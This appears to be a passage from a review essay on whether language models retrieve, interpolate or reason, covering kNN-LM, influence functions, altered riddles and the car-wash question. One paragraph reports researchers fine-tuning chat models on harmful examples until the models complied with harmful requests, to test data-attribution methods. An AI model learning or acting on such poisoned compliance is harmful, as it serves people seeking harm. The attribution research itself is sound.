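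Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared networks with nearest-neighbour methods more directly. They checked whether a network gave the same answers as a nearest-neighbour method applied to the network's own internal representations. On new data, the answers matched closely only for networks that had learned something general, not for those that had merely memorised their training data. In these experiments, nearest-neighbour behaviour on new data was therefore a sign of generalising, although critics usually take it as a sign of memorising.

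Despite the match, networks differ from nearest-neighbour methods. A nearest-neighbour method always gives the same results for given data and settings, but networks can memorise the same data in many different ways, according to *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019). The paper finds a qualitative difference between the two kinds of method.

### Inside or outside the hull

The convex-hull dispute rests on two apparently opposite findings. The one already described, that new points hardly ever fall inside the hull, comes from Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, who claim it for any data with more than about 100 dimensions. They started from a theorem of Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points scattered evenly in a ball. For a new point to have a good chance of falling inside the hull in $d$ dimensions, the number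 of stored points has to exceed roughly

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

This is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions, and more than $10^{27}$ for 200 dimensions. These numbers are only a guide, because the theorem describes what happens as $d$ grows without limit.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested the representations inside a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each representation has 512 numbers, and they kept only 10, 20 or 30 of these, chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

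| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 90 | 26 | 1 |

With all 512 numbers, almost nothing would be inside the hull. Because such networks classify images very well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether an image is inside the hull has little to do with whether it is classified correctly.

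Bonnasse-Gahot agreed about the curse of dimensionality but not about what it implies. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstruct the original 128. If the first network classifies just as accurately from the reconstructed numbers, the compressed version has kept everything needed for classification. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In these small spaces, nearly all the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

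The two findings are compatible because they concern different spaces. In the 128-number layer, most test images can still be outside the hull. In the earlier clock example, suppose a new pair of hours lies at 210 degrees on the circle, with stored pairs at 209 and 211. The new pair is midway between them along the circle, but in the flat plane that contains the circle it is outside the hull of the stored pairs, because the straight line between its neighbours passes just inside the curve. The gap is only 0.00015 of the circle's radius, but the new pair still counts as extrapolation under the hull definition. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also concludes that both accounts are probably right: most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie, but are extrapolation under the hull definition.

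Bonnasse-Gahot's other result matters more for the dispute about reasoning. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. An image's distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network classified it correctly much better than its position inside or outside the hull did. The network was more likely to misclassify an image inside the hull but far from every training image, and it usually classified correctly an image just outside the hull but close to a training image. The effect was mostly stronger in better networks.

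He took this as support for the critics, and it is for these networks, which did worse as images got further from the training data, as an interpolating method would. But he measured distance in the networks' own representations, after training. His best networks did well because they had learned to represent new images close to old ones of the same kind, not because they received easier images. Defenders of learned representations would expect this. The experiments also cover only image classifiers with ten possible answers, so we can't infer from them how quickly a language model's accuracy falls as questions become less familiar.

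### Interpolation in language models

Later work has begun to study language models directly. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes an experiment on six open models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. The experiment gradually blended the input representation of one word into that of another and recorded how the models' predictions changed. If a model simply interpolated, the probability of an answer halfway through should lie between its values at the two ends. In about 20% of cases, the probability fell outside that range by more than 0.05. This counts against the idea that the models simply interpolate between inputs. It is weak evidence about training examples, though, because blended words did not appear in training and the two ends were not stored answers.

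A definition that avoids hulls may be more useful. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) bases its definition on how much models of a given kind that agree perfectly on the training texts can disagree about a text at a distance $\delta$ from them. At $\delta = 0$ the models can't disagree. Further out, the disagreement can grow, and the larger it gets, the less the training data determine what the model will say.

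The three one-weight models fit this definition. They agree at $x = 3$, but at $x = 10$ their answers are 9, 30 and 100. If training could produce any of the three, the example at $x = 3$ does not determine the answer at $x = 10$. That one example is enough to determine it if the network's design allows only models of the form $y = wx^2$. So how far a model can go beyond its data depends as much on which models its design and training favour as on how far the new question is from the old ones.

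## Whether the nearest training examples are the ones that produce the answer

If the nearest-neighbour comparison is literally true, the training documents closest to a question should also be the ones that cause the answer. But the two sets could easily differ. The text closest to the question about soup on a table might be a recipe, while the model's tendency to answer "colder" might come mostly from physics lessons and complaints about cold coffee. Domingos's formula doesn't settle whether the two sets match, because examples that are similar by his measure don't have to look alike.

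### A model with a real nearest-neighbour memory

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, attached an actual nearest-neighbour method to a language model. They ran a trained model over its own training text, 103 million words of Wikipedia. At each word they stored the model's representation of the preceding text, along with the word that came next. The combined system, kNN-LM, predicts the next word of a new text as follows:

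1. The model turns the new text into a representation and calculates its usual probabilities for the next word, $p_{\text{LM}}$.
2. A search finds the 1,024 stored representations nearest to the new one.
3. Each neighbour votes for the word that followed it, with a vote proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its squared distance. The votes give a second set of probabilities, $p_{\text{kNN}}$.
4. The system mixes the two:

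$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight given to the memory's prediction. Suppose the memory gives "colder" a probability of 0.7 and the model alone gives it 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Adding the memory lowered the model's perplexity on new text from 18.65 to 16.12. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.25, which gave the network's own prediction three quarters of the weight. The memory helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly duplicate one in the training text.

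This memory contained only text the model had trained on. If the network already worked by finding similar training passages and copying what came next, adding that process again should have made little difference. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) tests whether memorised text alone explains the gain by replacing the memory with a network that had overfitted its training data. That network helped very little. So in these fairly small models, learning from a text does not have the same effect as looking things up in it.

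Guessing the next word of a Wikipedia article often takes knowledge but rarely much reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tried kNN-LM on 20 tasks, using three models with seven or eight billion weights. One of their memories held 610 million words and word parts from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held mathematics textbooks. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B with the general memory:

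| Test | Model alone (%) | With memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews: positive or negative? | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Film reviews: positive or negative? | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.8 | 38.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a story goes on) | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 69.4 | 70.3 |

The nearest-neighbour memory helped with judging reviews, where similar wording usually means a similar verdict, but it lowered scores on science and arithmetic. On the two commonsense tests, HellaSwag scores fell for all three models, while WinoGrande scores rose for two and stayed the same for the third. The evidence that such a memory doesn't help with reasoning is therefore stronger for science questions than for common sense.

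Some of the mistakes are easy to trace to the stored passages. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model answered Tesco without the memory and Asda with it, because one of the nearest stored passages contained "supermarket giant" followed by "Asda". When asked how many instruments someone has with three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the model answered 11 without the memory. With the memory it answered 10, after retrieving passages about journey times and password lengths in which the next word was also a number.

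Geng and colleagues also put the test questions and their answers into the memory, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 56% to 96% on one set of science questions, but only from 25% to 50% on questions that require combining two facts. They see this as a limit on how much such a memory can help with reasoning. But part of the cause may be how the memory's predictions were mixed with the network's. The memory's weight, $\lambda$, was only 0.1 or 0.2 in their main experiments, so a confident prediction from the network could override the right answer from the memory.

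We can't infer much from this about how the models work without the memory, because the memories were separate collections and the models' own training text may contain closer examples. But the model that counted 11 instruments can't have been copying the nearest passages in the memory, which pointed to 10 and 14.

Retrieval helps with reasoning if the stored items are procedures. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, split the written reasoning of earlier models into 32 million short entries, each pairing a small question with a procedure for answering it. A model working on a new problem searches for similar small questions and reads their procedures before it continues. Across six mathematics, science and coding tests, this improved accuracy by 19.5% over no retrieval, and by 8.9% over using the same amount of computing for extra attempts.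 Retrieving ordinary documents helped such models little and sometimes made them worse. In this system, the model finds a suitable procedure by resemblance but still has to carry it out.

### Estimating which documents caused an answer

The most direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and ask the question again. For a large language model, each test would take about as much computation as the original training. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining.

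Suppose a document $z$ had counted slightly more in training. The weights would have settled in a slightly different place, and that shift would have changed the probability of the model's answer to a question $q$. The influence of $z$ on $q$ estimates this change, for each unit of extra emphasis on $z$:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the document, and $\nabla L(z)$ lists how fast that loss changes as each weight changes. $L(q)$ is the loss on the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves near the trained weights, and its inverse converts a gradient into a change in the weights. A positive influence means the document made the answer more probable.

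A model with one weight shows how accurate the influence function's estimate can be. Suppose the model predicts the hardness of the floor in the six recorded falls from the earlier example, and can only give the same number every time. If training minimises the squared error, that number is the average, 6. The influence function predicts that removing the fall onto concrete, which has a hardness of 10, would lower the number by (10 − 6)/6, or about 0.67. The true drop is 0.8, because the other five falls average 5.2.

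Without $H$, the formula is close to Domingos's similarity measure $K_t$ at the end of training. Ranking training examples by influence therefore also ranks them by similarity, though not by similarity of wording.

For a language model, $H$ has too many entries to calculate, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extends the technique to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Earlier work had applied it only to networks with up to 300 million.

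### Answers to facts, procedures for reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines or simple equations. For every question, the researchers ranked all 5 million documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

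| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

Answers to the reasoning questions almost never appeared, even though the researchers counted an answer as present when two documents supplied the steps separately, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in the other.

The slope questions best indicate what mattered instead. The slope of a line through two points is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance, so the points (1, 2) and (3, 8) give 6/2 = 3. Documents that explain this calculation, in mathematics or in computer code, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. There was no such correlation for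 most factual questions, and the correlation mostly disappeared for questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning.

These results are good evidence that the models weren't retrieving answers to the reasoning questions. They are weaker evidence about whether the models interpolated between worked examples or learned a procedure. Many of the influential documents contain similar arithmetic with other numbers, and a model that blended worked examples would also rely on the same documents for many questions. The influence of documents that state the slope formula in letters is harder to explain as blending, because they contain no numerical answer to blend.

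An answer can rank highly only if it is in the sample. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found steps of the solution, outside the top 500, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For those questions, the models had seen the step, but it had little measured influence. However, they found a complete answer to only one arithmetic question, and only three steps for the slope and equation questions combined. The answers to the slope questions may therefore be missing from the top 500 mainly because the sample contained so few of them.

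The sample was also a small part of the pretraining text, so it could have missed rare but important documents. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it unlikely that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. They also left out the later stages of training and measured influence through only some of the network's layers.

### How reliable are the estimates?

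Other researchers have questioned influence functions themselves, including Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They trained two chat models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, after which the models complied with harmful requests. An influence method should trace this behaviour to the harmful examples. When these made up 8% of the mixture, the best influence method ranked a harmful example first only 7% of the time for one model and 21% for the other. Simply comparing the model's representations did so 98% and 96% of the time.

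The experiment shows that the harmful examples as a group caused the behaviour, since models trained only on harmless ones almost never complied. But it doesn't identify which harmful examples mattered most, so it gives the nearest-neighbour view less support than it seems to. In another test, Li and colleagues assumed that the influential examples were those of the same type as the question, which almost guarantees that a method that ranks by similarity will do well.

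Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem by training a model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents that state them. Ruis and co-workers' method found 70% of the true sources when one document stated each fact, but only 45% when 50 documents did. Comparing representations did badly throughout, the opposite of Li's result. Counting shared words worked well, mainly because the invented names identified the sources.

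Much of the problem came from the slope of the loss, which contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the correct word. If $p$ is 0.99, that word counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, so an influence function can miss a document because the model has learned it so well. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. These changes let six methods find 35 to 72 percentage points more of the true sources.

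This flaw could explain why answers were absent from Ruis's rankings. A model is very confident that 7 − 4 makes 3, and thousands of documents probably contain that sum, so the usual score would give each document little influence even if the model had memorised the answer from them. The flaw can't explain why documents about slopes ranked so highly for slope questions, so it weakens the evidence against stored answers more than the evidence for procedures.

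The estimates track real causes to some extent. On an existing set of factual questions, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 30% when they chose the documents with the method Ruis had used, and by 46% when they used the corrected version.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also retrained small models with and without the sentences relevant to a grammatical rule or a fact, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. They criticised earlier work, including Ruis's, for not checking that influential documents have the properties they should. On average the influential sentences were relevant, but often only indirectly. In their model trained on Wikipedia, among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both of the things the fact connects, such as Paris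 and France, and another 66% mentioned just one.

The retraining result may be more important than the rankings. The Wikipedia model gave correct answers for about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of one of these facts, along with many that mentioned one half, and trained a new model. It got only 261 of those facts wrong, about 40%. The filters may have missed some sentences, and the test supplied a list of possible answers, which makes educated guesses easier. Even so, a model can often give a correct factual answer without training on the sentences that most obviously supply it.

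### Similar text and influential text

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made the most direct comparison between nearness and influence. They trained a model with 8 billion weights and could search all 365 million passages of its pretraining text. For each of 5,415 facts, they used several methods to pick ten passages per method. Then they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

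| How they picked the passages | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Similar meaning, by a separate text-comparison model | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Influence | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The passages most similar to the question usually stated the fact, but they influenced the model less than other passages that often didn't state it. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the most influential passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which one could guess Dutch. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu.

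The comparison favours influence in one respect, because influence scores are built from the same gradients that determine what one more training step will do. The test also measures what the model could still learn from a passage after training, which may differ from what it learned the first time. The model might have nothing left to learn from a passage that taught it a fact early on. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between influential passages and those that state the fact may be smaller in current models.

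Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether 12 methods of ranking documents agree. The methods fall into four families, which rank by gradients of the loss, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. The researchers trained seven base models on each of five datasets, for 35 models in total, and ranked 1,000 random documents for each model. They call the correlation between the rankings by gradients and the rankings by text-comparison models "negligible".

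An easier test was to predict, from the scores one method gives two documents, which of them another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when the two methods were shared words and text-comparison models, neither of which uses the model being studied. Similarity to a question is therefore a poor guide to which of two documents has more estimated influence.

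These figures probably overstate the difference between nearness and causation. Among 1,000 random documents, few have anything to do with a given question, and the order of the irrelevant ones is largely arbitrary. Some slope-based methods also barely correlated with each other, so part of the disagreement comes from the influence estimates rather than from a gap between similarity and influence. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain models to see which rankings were right. Still, their result fits those of Chang and Sindlinger, and the finding that training on items similar but not equivalent to a test question doesn't raise scores.

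### From arithmetic to common sense

None of Ruis's reasoning questions involved common sense, and Chang's measurements concern facts. A model's answer to an everyday question, such as the one about the soup, may depend both on documents that state facts and on documents that show how to reason from them.

One experiment, in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), does connect procedures with common sense. It compares models that trained first on abstract procedural data with models that didn't. The first group did better on HellaSwag and on ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, without being trained specifically for either. The abstract data contains no everyday scenes that resemble a HellaSwag story, so the models can't have retrieved the answers from it. But the early training could have improved their representations, which would help a model whether it interpolates or applies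 procedures. HellaSwag is also a weak test of reasoning, as Gopher's scores without the questions showed.

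## What happens when a familiar problem is changed so that its usual answer is wrong

Tracing answers back to training documents is difficult, and researchers have hardly tried it for everyday questions. A simpler test, which needs only the model's answers, is to take a problem that appears all over the internet, change a word or two so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and ask the model the new version.

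As with the soup on the table, a model that retrieves will give the original problem's answer. A model that interpolates will do the same unless its representation separates the two versions, while a model that works from the content of the question will give the new answer. Altered questions therefore distinguish these models better than any other test based on behaviour alone.

### Changing only the numbers

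Early tests of this kind changed details that shouldn't affect how to solve the problem. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and co-workers turned GSM8K's arithmetic word problems into templates and filled in new values. A model that had memorised the published problems should do worse on the new ones. But the strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B, mostly handled the new versions well, according to Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026).

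Nezhurina and colleagues got more dramatic results from an easier puzzle, the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, first released in May 2024. Alice has a certain number of brothers and a certain number of sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never got it right. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from almost 0% to almost 100% depending only on the numbers in the puzzle. Yet models that failed could usually give the number of girls in the family, which is the same sum.

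Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the puzzle and solved nearly every version of it, but did badly on a close variant with both Alice and Bob that Nezhurina and colleagues had not yet released. They suspected that the puzzle was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce the same pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from about 0% to nearly 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed the variant. Training on near-copies can therefore make a model look as if it has learned a general method, though the experiment doesn't prove that this happened to Claude.

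Models trained to write long chains of thought did better, but not all of them did well. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%. A smaller model trained on its outputs scored 0.3%, despite getting 94% on a test of much harder mathematics. Although all these models are now old, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini already averaged above 70% on three versions of the puzzle, and changing the numbers made little difference to their scores. Their training data is secret and may have included similar puzzles.

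### Riddles without the trick

Changing the numbers in the Alice problem doesn't change the method for solving it. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes problems so that the usual method gives the wrong answer. In one example, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which involves no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

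They made 30 such pairs. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults at Princeton answered six questions each.

| | Real riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People: correct | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Models: looked for a trick | 82.7 | 49.7 |
| People: looked for a trick | 63.3 | 11.6 |

Models and people had nearly the same overall accuracy, 68% and 66%, but all nine models did worse on the altered riddles, while people did worse on the originals. In 91% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, the mistake was using an unnecessary trick.

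To check whether the models had memorised the originals, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. Greater memorisation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original and 0.76 for the twin, which would cut an even chance on the twin to 43%.

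This is the study's best evidence of retrieval because it links a specific mistake to a specific stored text. But the effect is modest. If models only returned stored answers, a model that had memorised a riddle would almost never answer the changed version correctly.

None of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before answering, and their instructions were to give one definitive answer and explain it in one sentence. So the study roughly measured how the models answer without deliberation, and they still differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 91% of the time overall, lost the least accuracy on the altered riddles and answered most of them literally. Each of the other eight models answered more than a third of them as if they contained a trick.

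Some of the altered riddles are also strange. One asks how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board. Anyone asked "how is that possible?" about something so ordinary might reasonably suspect a catch. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it makes sense to look for a trick when nearly all questions of this form have one. They reply that the models still didn't check whether this question needed one. That seems right, but failing to check is a narrower fault than being unable to reason.

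The people had a small advantage over the models, which saw each question on its own. Each person answered three real and three altered riddles in random order, so they could discover that some of the questions were straightforward.

### Why people did well here and badly on the soup

In Studdiford and Lupyan's study of everyday scenes, most people wrongly said that soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. In the riddle study, people answered four in five altered questions correctly. People seem to have matched patterns in the first study and read carefully in the second.

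Differences in what was familiar to people and to the models explain much of the disagreement. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, which removed only eight of 600. Their participants therefore had almost no remembered answers to mislead them, whereas the models had probably read these riddles many times. Unlike the riddles, everyday situations such as a stove heating soup are familiar to people too.

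People also tend to take questions at face value, which gives the right answer to a riddle whose trick has been removed but the wrong answer to one that still has it. In the soup question, the ordinary expectation about stoves is misleading. People could have got these scores by relying on their first expectation in both studies.

They did more than that in the riddle study, since they looked for tricks five times as often in the real riddles as in the altered ones. But the study can't show whether people resist a familiar answer better than models do, because hardly any of the answers were familiar to the people tested. A fairer comparison would be to teach people the 30 riddles, wait a few weeks, and then give them the altered versions.

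### Should you walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin posted a question that soon spread across social media. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? All four chatbots in the post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

This is also an altered problem, although nobody adapted it from a particular original. Advice about short trips nearly always favours walking, but here one unstated fact makes that advice wrong. Li and co-workers call such a fact a hidden constraint.

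A few days later Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reported a larger test for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 models answered "walk". Over ten attempts, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Some answers were right only by accident. Perplexity's Sonar's answer was to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer mentioned that you might need to drive the car into the wash, but still recommended walking.

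Opper also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and 71.5% said "drive". GPT-5 did about as well, getting it right seven times out of ten. The people only had to press one of two buttons and had no reason to think for long, so some of the other 28.5% were probably careless. Still, the result shows that not everyone gets this question right automatically.

### How a hidden constraint changes the answer

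A model can say "drive" without taking the car into account, for example because it tends to choose the safer-sounding option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore looked at how the answer changes as the situation changes. They took seven models with public weights and calculated a score for each distance $d$:

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

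A score of 0 means the two answers are equally probable. A score of 2.2 means walking is nine times as probable as driving, and −2.2 means the reverse.

The experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to a car wash and a coffee shop. The score should fall as the distance to the coffee shop grows. Distance is irrelevant for the car wash, so a model that applied the constraint as a strict rule would have the same negative score at every distance.

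No model had a flat line. In all seven, the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve, only lower:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across the models, so the hidden constraint always moved the answer in the right direction. But in six of the seven models the effect was too weak at short distances. Those models did not switch to driving until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

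The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance because its score only weakly favoured walking to begin with, not because it treated the constraint as a rule. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, or a 71% chance of walking. A shift of −2.5 lowers the score to about −1.6, or a 17% chance.

This looks more like blending than like a procedure that first checks whether the car needs to come along. The model seems to add up considerations, including how people usually make short trips. It would be wrong to call this retrieval, because a stored answer to another question about a short trip wouldn't change consistently with the destination.

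The method is limited, though, because it made the models answer immediately, without writing any steps first. In Opper's test, where models gave reasons and the distance was 50 metres, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once in ten attempts. A model's immediate preference can evidently differ from the answer it gives in use.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. Each pair has one scenario with a hidden constraint and another in which a small edit removes it. For example, one scenario involves a couch that is too heavy to carry, and changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the easy option the right one. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the scenarios, chose the more cautious option.

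| | Constraint applies: cautious option is right (%) | Constraint removed: cautious option is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 10 |

All ten models made the second mistake more often than the first. They applied constraints that weren't there, which is like telling someone to drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that just followed the obvious cue would never do this, because in the second version the cue and the facts both favour the easy option. DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart about as well as people did, although the people's score is inflated because their answers also determined which scenarios were kept.

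Models still did worst on constraints like the one in the original question, where an object has to be at the destination. They answered these correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. On average, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

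Models that recommend walking surely have the information that a car wash needs a car, and several researchers have tried to get them to use it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, the model never answered correctly. Telling it the car's model and where the car was parked raised its score to 30%. Making it state the situation and the task before answering raised the score to 85%.

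The benefit depends on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same technique. Its score fell to between 0% and 30% when the technique was one part of a long set of instructions from a real product.

Neither experiment included a version in which walking was the right answer, so some of the gain could be a general shift towards "drive". Results from Li and colleagues support this concern. They tried three kinds of instruction on four models, using their paired scenarios, and only one of the 12 combinations made a model reliably better at telling the versions apart. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions didn't help it when a constraint applied, and made it invent constraints 5 percentage points more often when none applied. However, all 100 correct answers in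 the follow-up mentioned that the car had to be there, which counts in Jo's favour.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that models have the relevant knowledge but that eye-catching details suppress it. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each impossibility with numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 55% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. More numbers led to more failures. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept the questions that a strong model had got wrong.

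Wu and colleagues then took cases in which four of the models had mentioned that a request was impossible but complied anyway, and asked the models about the impossibility directly. More than 90% of the new answers were right. This supports suppressed knowledge less strongly than it seems to, because a model that had already mentioned the problem was bound to know about it. The experiment doesn't address the more interesting question of whether models also have this knowledge when they never mention the problem.

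### Newer models, with and without extended reasoning

Hay of IBM blamed the car wash failures mainly on small models and on models with "thinking", or extended reasoning, switched off. Tests from May 2026 mostly fit this explanation. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked the question once in each mode of many chatbots. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 were wrong with thinking off and right with it on, while GPT-5.4 was wrong both times. With thinking off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word. This suggests that the app took the answer from one shared source, so the four wrong answers may be a single failure.

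Extended reasoning isn't always necessary or helpful. *The Carwash Test*, by chorrocks, describes an earlier round in which Claude Opus 4.6 was right with and without extended reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three of its modes. In April, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in its chain of thought, then treated the question as a riddle and changed its answer to "walk". By May it still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer.

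The car wash question seems to be easy for newer models. On a page from Opper, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both answer "drive", and Claude's answer calls it a "classic trick question". Another Opper page shows an answer that appears to cite web pages about the test itself. "Drive" is now the familiar answer, so a model could get the question right by retrieval. A useful test would now have to ask about the gift card instead.

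*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more recent test that avoids this problem by keeping most of its questions private. It has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

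| Model | One attempt (%) | All 16 right, most reasoning tested (%) | All 16 right, little reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 65.5 |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 attempts at a question to be right. Some drop is inevitable because each extra attempt is another chance to make an error. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right on only 70% of questions ($0.978^{16}$). It does much better because it fails a few questions consistently and answers the rest reliably.

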